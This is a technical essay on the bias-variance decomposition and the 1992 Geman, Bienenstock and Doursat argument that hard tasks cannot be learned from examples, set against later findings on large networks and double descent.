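# The Bias-Variance Dilemma in Neural Networks, and Whether Very Large Training Corpora Have Dissolved It

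## Bias, variance and learning from examples

The bias-variance dilemma is a claim about how much data a general-purpose learning machine needs. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, argued that hard tasks of perception and thought would require an impractically large amount, so a neural network could not learn them from examples alone. Networks trained on trillions of words now do much of what the paper said could not be learned this way, which raises the question of whether very large training sets have dissolved the dilemma or whether it persists in another form.

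Learning from examples starts with pairs of inputs and labels. An input is a list of numbers describing a case, and its label is the answer for that case. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) use the example of telling electrons from protons. The input is the energy that a particle leaves in each sensor of a detector, and the label is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. A training set is a random draw of such pairs, and the training distribution is the mix of cases they are drawn from, including how often each case occurs.

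A neural network is a function that turns an input into a prediction using adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the network's average error on the training set. A common measure of error is squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. A lookup table of stored answers would score perfectly on the training set, so the important measure is test error, the average error on new cases from the same distribution that were not used in training.

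### Splitting the error

For a fixed new input, the truth *t* is the average label over all cases with that input. Individual labels may scatter around *t*, and that scatter is noise. The network's prediction *f* depends on which training set happened to be drawn, because a different set leads to different weights and a different *f*. The average of *f* over all training sets of the same size that could have been drawn is *m*.

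The first step is to separate out the noise. For a new label *y*, the error *y* − *f* is the sum of *y* − *t* and *t* − *f*. Squaring that sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(*y* − *t*)(*t* − *f*). The new case is independent of the training data (University of Michigan lecture notes, 2024), so *y* − *t* averages to zero whatever *f* is, and the cross term does too. The average squared error is therefore the noise, which no learner can remove, plus (*f* − *t*)².

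The same trick then works on (*f* − *t*)², with *m* slipped into the middle:

(*f* − *t*)² = (*f* − *m*)² + (*m* − *t*)² + 2(*f* − *m*)(*m* − *t*)

Now average over training sets. The factor *m* − *t* is the same number for every training set, so it comes outside the average. Inside remains *f* − *m*, the distance of one prediction from the average prediction, and its average is *m* − *m*, which is zero. The cross term vanishes, and the result is the bias-variance decomposition:

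expected squared error = noise + (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*f* − *m*)²

The gap *m* − *t* is the bias, which has nothing to do with social prejudice. The last term is the variance. (Some papers, including that of Geman and colleagues, write "bias" for the squared gap.)

Suppose the truth at some point is 10, the labels carry no noise, and only three training sets are possible, all equally likely. Learner A predicts 7, 8 and 9. Its average prediction is 8, so the bias is −2 and the squared bias is 4. The variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Squared bias and variance add up to 4.67, which is also the average of the squared errors, 9, 4 and 1. The two totals match because the cross terms for the three training sets, +4, 0 and −4, cancel.

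Learner B predicts 6, 10 and 14. Its average is right, so its squared bias is 0, but its variance is (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or 10.67, which is all of its error. A is the better choice for anyone who has only one training set, even though B is right on average.

Averaging the predictions reverses the ranking. B's three predictions average 10, so its error disappears, while A's average 8, leaving an error of 4. In general, averaging predictions from several independent training sets divides the variance by the number of sets and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging two copies of B gives an expected error of 5.33, and averaging ten gives 1.07, but averaging any number of copies of A never brings the expected error below 4.

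An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained models. Geman and colleagues trained 100 small networks, each on its own set of 100 points, to tell whether a point lay above or below a wavy line. The labels near the line were partly random. Variance contributed about 0.13 to the error of a single network and squared bias about 0.05. The average of all 100 networks followed the truth well, except at the far left and right and at the peaks and valleys of the wave, where the networks made the same mistake.

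Practitioners seldom have 100 fresh training sets. They usually build an ensemble by training every network on the same data from different starting weights, and averaging those networks can remove only the variation caused by the starting weights.

### One setting that moves both terms

The *k*-nearest-neighbours method has no weights. It stores the training set and predicts the label of a new input by averaging the labels of the *k* closest stored inputs. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) trace its error to two sources. The neighbours lie near the new input rather than exactly on it, so the method averages true values at slightly different inputs, which produces bias. The neighbours' labels are also noisy, and averaging *k* of them divides the noise variance by *k*.

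Suppose, for example, that a model has to predict the height of a hill's summit. The hill's true height at distance *d* from the summit is 10 − *d*²/2. The training inputs are the summit and the points at distances 1, 2 and 3 on either side, and their labels have noise with a variance of 4.

| Neighbours (*k*) | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
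| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 4.57 |

With one neighbour, the prediction is right on average but very noisy. With seven it is steady, but it falls two units below the summit because it averages in lower points from the slopes. Three neighbours work best here, but the best number depends on the noise. On their wavy-line task, Geman and colleagues got the lowest error with two or three neighbours when the line fully determined the labels, and with eight or nine when the labels near it were partly random.

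More data also changes the trade-off, because the method can average over more neighbours without using such distant ones. Halving the spacing between the training inputs on the hill puts seven neighbours within 1.5 of the summit. The squared bias at *k* = 7 then drops from 4 to 0.25, and the sum drops from 4.57 to 0.82, which is now the lowest in the column.

### What a method assumes, and what data can replace

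Statisticians classify methods by how much they assume. A parametric method fixes the form of the answer in advance, such as a straight line, and estimates only a few numbers from the data. A few data points are enough if the true relationship is a straight line, but if it is a curve, even the best line stays wrong however much data arrives. A nonparametric method, of which nearest neighbours is the standard example, assumes no fixed form and grows more flexible with more data. A network of fixed size is strictly parametric, because its weights can express only a limited range of functions, but Geman and colleagues count neural networks as nonparametric because the designer can enlarge the network as the training set grows. They also note that a parametric method can win on a small training set even when its assumed form is wrong, which explains why Learner A beats Learner B.

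The great attraction of nonparametric methods is that they can be consistent, meaning that they reach the best possible answer as the training set grows without limit. The Carnegie Mellon University notes show that if the number of neighbours, *k*, stays fixed, the error of nearest-neighbour prediction approaches 1 + 1/*k* times the unavoidable error from noise, so using a single neighbour gives twice that error even with unlimited data. For the method to be consistent, *k* has to grow with the training set, but slowly enough that the furthest of the *k* neighbours still converges to the new input.

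A consistent method can still need a very large amount of data. According to the same notes, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*p*), where *n* is the number of examples and *p* the number of measurements in each input. Halving that distance takes twice as many examples with one measurement, 1,024 times as many with ten, and about a million times as many with twenty.

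A flexible method trained on limited data risks overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data so that error on new data rises. One nearest neighbour is an extreme case. Every training point is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero whatever the data look like, and choosing *k* by training error would always give *k* = 1. The standard precaution is to hold back some labelled data and choose settings by the error on that data.

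Regularisation is any method that makes a model less likely to fit its data too closely. Weight decay, the most common, shrinks a network's weights during training. Early stopping ends training once the error on held-back data stops falling. Duarte and colleagues explain that regularisation works because adding a little bias can often reduce variance a lot. Going from one neighbour to three on the hill had this effect, adding 0.11 to the squared bias and cutting the variance by 2.67.

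### Language models and other sources of randomness

The modern side of the question mostly concerns pretrained language models. These are very large neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Nobody has to write labels because the label for any stretch of text is the token that follows it. The trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write an answer, it typically draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same model can produce different answers to the same question.

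Pretraining measures error with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The derivation above was for squared error and does not carry over directly. Neal (2019), in the master's thesis *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, writes that cross-entropy has no such clean, additive split, but it does have one if the "average prediction" is defined differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, average the logarithms of the predicted probabilities and rescale the result so that the probabilities sum to one. With this average, the expected error divides into a bias part and a variance part much as before.

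A bigger source of confusion is what the average runs over. The derivation averaged over training sets, but two networks that start from different random weights can end up different even when trained on identical data. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) therefore separates the variance due to sampling the data from the variance due to the training process. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, set out several conventions for handling the extra randomness, and the choice among them can change how much of the error counts as bias and how much as variance. Suppose Learner B's predictions of 6, 10 and 14 came from three different starts, and the training set made no difference. If the average covers the starts, the squared bias is 0 and the variance is 10.67. If one instead computes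 bias and variance for each start and then averages them, a convention that Adlam and Pennington call "semi-classical", the same predictions give a squared bias of 10.67 and a variance of 0.

Hägele and colleagues measure bias and variance in one trained model, without retraining it. They usually collect at least 30 answers to each question and average over the randomness in those answers and, on some tests, in the worked examples that come with the question. Under this convention, a mistake that the model makes every time counts as bias, even if a different training set would have prevented it. So a finding that a language model's errors are "mostly variance" in this sense is not evidence that its training set was too small.

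### Decomposition, trade-off and dilemma

The decomposition is algebra. It holds for any learner under squared error, and no experiment could refute it.

The bias-variance trade-off is the empirical claim that changing a learner to lower its bias, for instance by enlarging the model, raises its variance. Test error plotted against model size would then form a U, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes as the classical picture. The hill example shows this trade-off as *k* changes, but the algebra does not require it. Neal observes that lower bias would require higher variance if the total error stayed constant, and nothing keeps it constant. A learner that predicted 9, 10 and 11 would have no bias and the same variance as Learner A. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls "trade-off" a misnomer, because ensembles and some single models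 can be low in both. Large networks can also depart from the U through double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak where the model can just fit its data, and falls again as the model grows.

The dilemma concerns how much training data a network needs. A machine that can learn a hard task with little bias must be able to represent a vast range of possible answers, which makes it sensitive to its particular training set. According to the 1992 argument, only impossibly large training sets would reduce that sensitivity enough. Whether this is right depends on how fast the variance falls with more data on the task at hand, and on how much data anyone can get. The dilemma can therefore hold or fail independently of the trade-off between bias and variance. Even if the trade-off held for every network, enough data would resolve the dilemma. If variance instead shrank as networks grew,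 the dilemma would remain as long as the total error was too high with any obtainable amount of data.

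## The 1992 argument that complex tasks could not be learned from examples

Around 1990, much of the excitement about neural networks came from the hope that they would learn the rules of a task from labelled examples. Engineers who wanted a machine to recognise objects or imitate a specialist's judgement otherwise had the tedious job of working out those rules and writing them down. Geman and colleagues describe industrial and military scientists waiting for automatic target recognition, better speech recognition and expert systems that did not need knowledge entered by hand. Geman's group thought these hopes were misplaced because nobody could collect enough examples, and faster or more brain-like hardware would not change that.

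### From a guarantee to a dilemma

The argument starts from the view that neural networks are statistical estimators. A network trained to minimise squared error estimates the average label for each input. If the label is 1 for members of a class and 0 for everything else, that average is the probability that the input belongs to the class. Answering "member" whenever the probability exceeds one half divides the input space in two, and the surface between the two parts is the class boundary. Learning to classify therefore means estimating where that boundary lies. Like nearest-neighbour methods, neural networks estimate it nonparametrically, without fixing its shape in advance.

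The next premise is that such estimators can be consistent, which made the hope look well founded. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved that a network with one layer of hidden units (the computing elements between input and output) can approximate practically any function as closely as desired if it has enough of these units. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a given set of examples will find them.

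Geman and colleagues sketch the rest of the consistency proof, and its hardest step shows why flexible methods need so much data. If someone fixes a network's weights before looking at the data, its average error on the examples approaches its true error as examples accumulate, by the law of large numbers. But training uses those same examples to pick a function with a low error from all those the network could express, and that error may be low by chance. The training error reliably indicates the true error only if the two are close for every candidate function at once.

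The more candidate models there are to choose from, the more training examples are needed to rule out one that fits by luck. If there are 1,024 candidates whose yes-or-no answers are random, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets ten training examples all right. Training would then select it, even though it is useless on new cases. With twenty examples the chance drops to about 0.1%, but it rises back to 63% if there are about a million candidates.

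As the training set grows, the network therefore has to grow slowly enough to keep the variance under control. Geman and colleagues report that such proofs gave "prohibitively large" sample sizes, though they concede that these were worst-case figures with some room for improvement. Neal makes the stronger objection that the proofs give upper bounds, which show how many examples would be enough in the worst case. They cannot show that a large network will have high variance on the tasks people care about, because that would take a lower bound.

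The central step of the argument is that with a finite training set, as all real ones are, "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Geman and colleagues reason that a versatile machine is necessarily sensitive to the chance features of its own training set. They write that "dedicated machines are harder to build but easier to train".

The idea of this trade-off was already about forty years old in 1992. Neal traces it to the statistician Ulf Grenander, who called it an "uncertainty principle" in the early 1950s, and credits the 1992 paper with making it popular among neural network researchers. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025), a paper on how people learn categories, presents a milder form of the dilemma, in which the model must match the category boundary because a simple model underfits a complex boundary and a complex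 model overfits a simple one. Geman and colleagues go further, arguing that on hard tasks even a well-matched model, which gets the lowest error its training set allows, still has too much error.

The weak point in the argument is the word "necessarily". A learner that can represent a huge range of functions may still heavily favour some of them. Many different functions usually fit the same training set, and if training consistently produces similar ones, the predictions may change little from one training set to the next. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) describes large neural networks as shaped less by hard limits on what they can represent than by "soft constraints" that make some answers easier to reach. As evidence that flexible learners have such preferences, it cites experiments in which every "impossible" variant of English tested was harder to learn than English.

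Geman and colleagues could answer that a preference is another bias, which can help or harm depending on the task. They discuss regularisation, in which penalties favour smooth or simple functions within a very broad class. So the disagreement is about whether one general preference can suit many hard tasks or somebody has to design a new one for each.

### Why irregular boundaries were the hard case

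The number of examples needed to find a boundary depends on what the learner can assume about its shape. A straight boundary on a flat sheet has two unknown numbers, its slope and its height. Any example close to the line helps to determine both, and therefore the whole line. Even with 100 measurements per input, a flat boundary has only 100 unknown numbers, and a quadratic one has about 5,000.

An irregular boundary has no such short list. If the learner assumes only that nearby inputs tend to have the same label, an example near one stretch of the boundary does not help it locate a distant stretch, so each stretch needs its own examples on both sides.

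Geman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment based on the wavy-line task from their experiments. The wavy line is a sine curve that completes three periods across a rectangle 12 units wide and 3 units high. About two-thirds of the 100 training points fall at heights between the troughs and crests, where they can help trace the curve, so each period has roughly 22 useful points.

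If more periods are squeezed into the rectangle but the number of points stays at 100, each period has fewer points to define it. With 30 periods, there are about two useful points for each, and with 300, most periods have none. The learner has to fill in the missing stretches, and which ones it gets right depends on where the training points happened to fall. According to Geman and colleagues, general nonparametric methods will fail on a task like this.

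Their remedy is to build an assumption about the boundary into the learner. A learner that favours periodic boundaries, for example by building them out of sine waves, can use points from one period to locate the boundary in all the others. If it assumes a single sine wave, it only has to find the height, frequency and starting point, however many periods there are. But such a learner will do badly on a boundary that does not repeat.

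Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) later turned this example into a theorem for one family of methods, supplying the kind of lower bound that the worst-case proofs lacked. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* studies learners that place a bell-shaped bump, called a Gaussian kernel, on training examples. The learner gives each bump a positive or negative weight, adds up the weighted bumps, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Along any straight line, a sum of *k* bumps can change sign at most 2*k* times. A sine curve with 300 periods crosses the rectangle's horizontal midline 599 times between the two edges. Reproducing those crossings takes at least 300 bumps, and therefore at least 300 training examples, or one per period.

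Bengio and colleagues found a much worse case in parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. If all the bumps have the same width and sit on possible input strings, the learner needs bumps on at least half of those strings, which is 524,288 bumps for strings of 20 digits. But if the bumps can also sit anywhere in the space between the strings, 21 are enough. Parity is a simple function, and the larger number comes from restricting where the bumps can sit.

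Sine curves and parity both have very short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues point out that a learner would need few examples of either if it preferred functions that take little code to write in a language such as C, though they offer this as an illustration rather than a practical method. This preference is a bias, but it includes nothing specific to sine curves or parity. Their result supports Geman and colleagues' 1992 conclusion that some assumption beyond smoothness is needed, but it undercuts the idea that the assumption must come from knowledge of the particular task.

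### Two meanings of extrapolation

Points far to the left or right of the rectangle are also hard to classify. With few neighbours and a small training set, a nearest-neighbour method draws a boundary there that depends heavily on the few training points closest to the edge. As the number of neighbours and the training set both grow, the variance disappears and the boundary settles around the horizontal axis, but it may still be wrong. If the true curve continues to oscillate outside the rectangle, a flat boundary misclassifies nearly a third of the points between the heights of the curve's troughs and crests. More examples from inside the rectangle would not correct this error.

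Geman and colleagues conclude that extrapolation can be largely arbitrary. General-purpose methods tend to extend what they have learned in a smooth or simple way, but the true pattern may not continue that way.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat use the word "extrapolation" both for regions where training examples are too sparse and for regions from which no training example ever comes. More examples from the same distribution will eventually fill the sparse regions, and the guarantee of consistency applies there. It does not apply to the regions outside the distribution, where the learner needs either a correct assumption or a wider training distribution that covers some of them.

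### Reading every handwritten character

The paper's realistic example is a machine that can recognise every unambiguous handwritten character. The input is a raw digital image of a single character, written, drawn or etched with any tool on any material. The characters vary in style, size, position, orientation and stroke width, and the images vary in lighting, texture and shading. Some images are also noisy or damaged. By assumption, a human can label every one with certainty.

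The task's labels contain no noise, so the best possible error is zero, and the consistency theorems guarantee that a suitable sequence of growing networks would approach it. Geman and colleagues nevertheless say that a sufficiently large training set for such a task "exists only in theory". They considered the task harder than any character recognition problem that networks had solved by then.

If style, size, position, orientation, stroke width, lighting and texture each had only ten distinguishable settings, every character would have ten million versions. A learner that needed an example close to each version would require an enormous training set. One that could learn the effect of each factor separately would need far fewer examples, but Geman and colleagues saw no reason to expect a general-purpose network to generalise in that way.

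Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat give no estimate of how many examples the character task would take. Their claim that the number is out of reach rests on their general argument about coverage, but it is hard to judge from the size of the input how much coverage a learner needs. Bengio and colleagues note that if the data lie on a smooth surface inside the space of all inputs, nearest-neighbour methods are affected by the surface's number of dimensions, not by the number of measurements. A printed letter that only moves, turns and changes size traces out a surface with four dimensions, whether the image has 256 pixels or a million: two for position, one for rotation and one for size. Real handwriting varies in many more ways, but counting pixels can still make the task look much harder than it is.

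Many researchers at the time hoped that networks would learn this sort of structure. Hidden units can transform the input in almost any way, so training might lead them to form "internal representations" that capture the regularities of the task. Geman and colleagues, however, regarded hidden units as one of many nonlinear devices for achieving consistency, and saw no reason why units with adjustable weights should do much better than Gaussian kernels.

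This part of the argument is weak. Networks, kernels and nearest neighbours are all consistent, but that is no reason to prefer networks or to expect all three to perform equally well on a finite training set. Geman and colleagues found that their best network and their best ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier performed almost identically on a small set of handwritten digits, but this is evidence about one easy task with small networks. The theorem of Bengio and colleagues does not settle the question, because its limit on sign changes applies to Gaussian kernel machines and does not establish what networks with several layers can do.

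### Casting engine parts and judging loans

Geman and colleagues thought nonparametric methods had some uses. Their most striking success story comes from General Motors, which was making engine-block components by lost-foam casting. Workers make a Styrofoam model of the part, pack sand around it and pour in molten metal, which vaporises the foam and takes its place. Too many castings ended up as scrap, and engineers had identified 80 variables that might matter, including temperatures, pressures and the composition of the sand.

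The company had data on 470 castings. No single variable predicted success well, and neither did any obvious combination of a few. The statisticians then used CART, a method that divides the space of inputs into rectangular cells and estimates the chance of success in each. After they made several important changes to suit the realities of the factory, the method identified achievable settings that cut the scrap rate by more than 75%.

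This success seems to conflict with the argument. Even if each of the 80 variables could only be high or low, there would be about 10²⁴ combinations, and 470 examples cover almost none of them. Geman and colleagues answer that General Motors only needed to find one region where castings usually succeed and keep the factory inside it. It did not have to predict results for settings unlike any in the data, which would have been hazardous. A character reader can't be limited to familiar inputs in this way, because it must handle whatever people write.

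Their other case is the evaluation of loan applications, a much-advertised use of neural networks at the time. The input is about 20 variables, such as income, debts and credit history, and the output is the probability that the applicant will repay. A standard statistical model assumes a particular linear relationship between these variables and a transformed version of that probability, and this assumption may well be wrong. Lenders also had records of many thousands of past loans. Geman and colleagues thought a nonparametric method suited this problem because there were many examples, few variables and no trustworthy theory. They called such circumstances "rather uncommon".

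The loan case fits the argument less neatly than "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" suggests. Even if twenty variables can each be only high or low, they give about a million combinations, and many thousands of records do not cover those either. If networks do well on loans, it is presumably because the risk changes fairly smoothly with income and debt, or because real applicants fall into only a small part of that space. Neither property can be inferred from the number of variables. Tasks in vision or language could have the same properties, so the line between "relatively easy" tasks and impossible ones was less clear than it appeared in the paper.

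### Designing harmless bias

Geman and colleagues thought designers could escape the dilemma by giving up generality. The designer restricts the machine to a smaller class of functions, which lowers the variance because there are fewer candidates to choose from. The resulting bias is harmless as long as the class still contains the right answer for the task or something close to it, but it would hurt on a task whose answer lies outside the class.

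In an extreme version, the designer gives the machine a representation of objects that stays the same when an object moves or turns. The machine would then have little to learn except each object's name. It also could not tell whether an object was upside down. That is harmless for recognising a cup, but a digit reader with this bias would confuse 6 with 9.

Less drastic versions already existed. Several groups had found that networks with a constrained design could beat general-purpose ones. Geman and colleagues improved their own digit classifier by changing how it measured the distance between two images. They came to regard finding the right biases as harder and more fundamental than learning, and wrote that in many cases designing them "amounts to solving the problem".

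Brains learn some hard tasks quickly. Children often remember a new word after hearing it once or twice, which no method that has to cover the space of inputs could do. This is the obvious objection to Geman and colleagues' pessimism, but they take it as evidence for their view. They argue that learning from one or two examples seems to have little to do with statistical inference, so the child must already have the right structure in place.

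The example shows that a fast learner needs useful structure when it hears the new word, but not where that structure came from. A child who picks up a word in one hearing has spent years listening, looking and handling things, and may have acquired much of the structure in that time. Geman and colleagues mention that the brain's biases could come from individual development as well as evolution, but in their summary they say more firmly that important properties must be built in. Experience may tune these properties later, they write, but the machine will not learn them "in any statistically meaningful way". They do not consider at length that a machine might learn its biases from one very large body of data and then use them to learn something else from a few examples.

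### The six claims

Geman and colleagues present six claims as a single argument, but each can be right or wrong independently of the others. All but the first, which is algebra, are empirical.

1. **Error splits into bias and variance.** This is the bias-variance decomposition.
2. **Larger networks have lower bias and higher variance.** Geman and colleagues call this the basic trend in their results, although Neal argues that their own measurements do not support it.
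3. **Large enough training sets for hard tasks exist only in theory.** Since the paper sets no number, the test is whether a general-purpose network can do such a task well after training on a set that people can actually collect.
4. **Networks have no advantage over other nonparametric methods, such as kernels.** A fair test would give both the same examples and the same raw inputs.
5. **Interesting tasks demand extrapolation.** The training examples will never cover the possible inputs, so the machine has to generalise in ways that smoothness alone does not supply.
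6. **The important structure must therefore be built in.** This would be false if a network with little task-specific design could acquire the structure from its training data.

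## Experiments that measured bias and variance as networks grew

Geman and colleagues claimed that as a neural network gains hidden units, its bias falls and its variance rises. This is the easiest of their claims to test, but it requires training networks of several sizes on each of many training sets. In 1992, computing power limited those networks to at most 24 hidden units. Later groups could train networks more than a thousand times larger, and they mostly found that as networks grow, variance stops rising and then falls.

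Network size is rarely the only thing that changes, which makes its effect hard to isolate. The length of training, the size of the training steps and the starting weights also affect how much a network's predictions vary, and several of the experiments changed one of these along with network size.

### The 1992 measurements

In the first test, Geman and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 15 hidden units on the wavy-line task, once with clean labels and once with noisy ones. To make the noisy labels, they gave each point the label of a random spot within one unit of it.

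Networks with 15 hidden units had the lowest error when the labels were clean, but a single hidden unit was best when the labels were noisy. One hidden unit responds only to a point's distance from one straight line, so it can't follow the wave at all, yet it beat larger networks that could. The larger networks' extra variance outweighed their lower bias, which is the classical trade-off. With five hidden units, variance on the noisy task was more than twice the squared bias.

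The second test used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, each digit a grid of 16 by 16 black or white pixels. The writers had copied a standard model of each digit, which made the task rather easy, so Geman and colleagues flipped each pixel with a probability of 20% to make it harder. They set aside half the digits for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the other half, usually 50 sets for each network size.

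In a network with four hidden units, bias fell and variance rose during training. Test error was lowest after about 100 steps, although the fit to the training data kept improving afterward. For each network size, the group therefore used the number of steps that gave the lowest total error.

The best networks reached an error of about 2, which corresponds to mislabeling roughly 40% of the digits. Bias fell as the networks grew, but variance dipped at the largest sizes. Geman and colleagues still wrote that "the basic trend is what we expect". They attributed the dip to incomplete convergence in training, and perhaps to early stopping.

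Neal reads the same plots differently, noting that variance falls over roughly the last two-thirds of the graph in the digit experiment, and already falls between 7 and 15 hidden units in the clean wavy-line experiment. Neal concludes that there was never strong evidence for a bias-variance trade-off as neural networks grow, and that the 1992 group explained away a result that contradicted their claim.

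Neal has the better case on the digits. Part of the drop at the last point may be an artefact, because the group trained only 10 networks with 24 hidden units, and their formula gives a variance about 8% lower with 10 networks than with 50. That can't explain a decline that starts much earlier. Early stopping might explain it, but if the choice of stopping time can make variance fall, it can also make variance rise, and then the plot is poor evidence for either view. Of the three network experiments, only the noisy wavy-line task clearly fits the 1992 claim.

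### Large networks that did not overfit

Martin and Pittman had already raised doubts about the claim in 1991, when they reported that limiting the size of networks trained to read hand-printed letters and digits gave only marginal and inconsistent benefits. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles tested the claim directly in *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000).

The first experiment used 21 noisy points from a sine curve. A polynomial of order 20, with one coefficient per point, matched the training data well but was badly off between the points. A network with 50 hidden units and 151 weights, about seven times the number of points, fitted a reasonable curve even when trained to completion.

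The main experiment covered seven problems, including pronouncing English text, controlling a robot arm and steering a car. The training sets were deliberately small, at 100 to 1,000 examples, and the networks had from 2 to 800 hidden units. All the networks were trained with early stopping. The largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the problems, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm statistically. A network that was a little too small usually performed worse than one that was far too large.

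Caruana and colleagues argue that this happens because networks learn simple functions before complicated ones. Training starts from small weights, and complicated functions need large weights, which take many steps to build up. To check this, they trained a network with 800 hidden units on the pronunciation task and compared its predictions, after each pass through the data, with those of the best smaller networks. Its predictions most closely matched those of the 10-unit network at first, then the 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one, and so on. Stopping the large network early therefore gives much the same function as training a smaller one.

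The training method also affected overfitting. On one test problem, a faster method called conjugate gradient reached a lower training error than ordinary training but overfitted much more, even though the number of weights was the same. This supports the objection that a flexible network is not necessarily sensitive to the particular data it was trained on.

The experiment does not measure variance. Test error can keep falling while variance rises, as long as bias falls faster. Neal gives the example of boosting, which adds up many simple predictors. On some problems, its test error falls and then levels off as predictors are added, while its variance keeps growing at a slowing rate.

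### Variance from the data and variance from the start

In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal and six co-authors measured bias and variance in neural networks. They knew of no such measurements published since 1992. They used networks with one hidden layer, as in 1992, but made them up to 10,000 units wide. The data included MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They left out weight decay and other deliberate regularisation, and generally kept training long after the networks had fitted every training example.

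Both bias and variance fell as the networks got wider. This held with and without early stopping, which weakens the 1992 explanation of the dip. It also held with only 100 training digits, when variance should be highest. On a noisy sine curve with 80 training points, networks with 15 hidden units produced visibly different curves from run to run, and the curves varied much less with 10,000 units.

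The group then split the variance in two. Suppose two training sets and two random starts give these four predictions:

| | Start 1 | Start 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set 1 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Training set 2 | 10 | 14 | 12 |

The four predictions average 11 and have a variance of 5. Within each training set, the two starts give a variance of 4. The averages for the two training sets, 10 and 12, have a variance of 1. These two parts always add up to the total, so researchers can track each part separately as the network grows.

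In wide networks, the variance due to random initialization shrank with width, while the variance due to the training set rose slowly and then levelled off. Total variance therefore fell because networks became less dependent on their initialization, not because they needed less data. The 1992 dilemma concerns the variance due to the training set, since a larger training set would reduce it. Geman and colleagues were right that this variance rises at first, but wrong to fear that it would keep climbing as networks grew.

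The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the group made each training set by drawing examples at random from one original set, with repeats allowed. Such a set contains, on average, only about 63% of the distinct examples, and different sets overlap heavily, so the result only approximates what new data would show. Second, in the test with 100 digits, the group tuned the step size separately for each width. When all widths shared one step size, the curve was U-shaped again. The group argues, reasonably, that a fair comparison gives each network a step size that suits it, but this limits the result to well-tuned networks.

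When the group enlarged networks by adding layers instead of width, variance went up. In plain networks it rose roughly in line with depth. With more carefully chosen starting weights it rose slowly, adding only about 0.1% to the test error between 25 and 200 layers. So something like the 1992 trade-off survives for depth, though it is small in well-built networks.

### The peak where a network can just fit its data

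If variance rises and then falls as networks grow, test error might have a bump at intermediate sizes. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found such a bump in several kinds of model and named the pattern double descent.

Their clearest case is a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST digits and varied the number of hidden units. Below 10,000 units, the test error followed the classical U-shaped curve. At 10,000 units, where the model can only just fit every training example, it could not classify new digits. With more units, the error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U. The best model was the limit with infinitely many units, a Gaussian kernel machine.

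Researchers observed double descent before it had that name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces it back to 1989 work on simple linear classifiers, three years before the bias-variance paper. Belkin and colleagues suggest that people overlooked it because the peak is narrow, so an experiment that skips the critical sizes will miss it, and because regularisation and early stopping flatten it.

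For ordinary networks, in which training adjusts all the weights, their rule of thumb is that the peak should come where the number of weights equals the number of training examples times the number of outputs. With 4,000 digits and ten classes, that is 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units, and the peak appeared there.

For the 1992 digit experiment, with 200 training digits and ten outputs, the same rule gives a threshold of 2,000 weights. A network for 16-by-16 images reaches that size at seven or eight hidden units. The plot runs to 24 units, and the decline in variance that Neal points out covers about the last two-thirds of it, so variance starts to fall at about the size the rule predicts. This is only suggestive, because early stopping kept those networks from fitting their data exactly. On the 1992 wavy-line task, the largest network had 61 weights for 100 training points, which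 is below the threshold, so the noisy version could not have shown a second descent.

A problem with Belkin and colleagues' evidence from fully trained networks is that they changed the training procedure at the threshold, exactly where the peak appears. They started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one, but started those above it from random weights. They also changed the step sizes and the stopping rule at that point. When they repeated the MNIST experiment with random starts throughout, the results were noisier but the peak remained.

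In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) ran a better-controlled test with modern networks. They varied the width of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and trained every size the same way, with 4,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 with 10 to 20% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones, test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again as width increased. With the original labels there was only a plateau. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, a peak appeared even without added noise. A peak also appeared in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, when they were trained to translate about 160,000 German sentences.

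Their explanation of the peak is informal. At the threshold there is effectively only one function the network can use to fit the data, and making that function fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A larger network has many functions that fit, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with little harm to its other predictions. In an ensemble experiment, averaging several networks helped a great deal near the threshold, so much of the peak must be variance, which supports this explanation.

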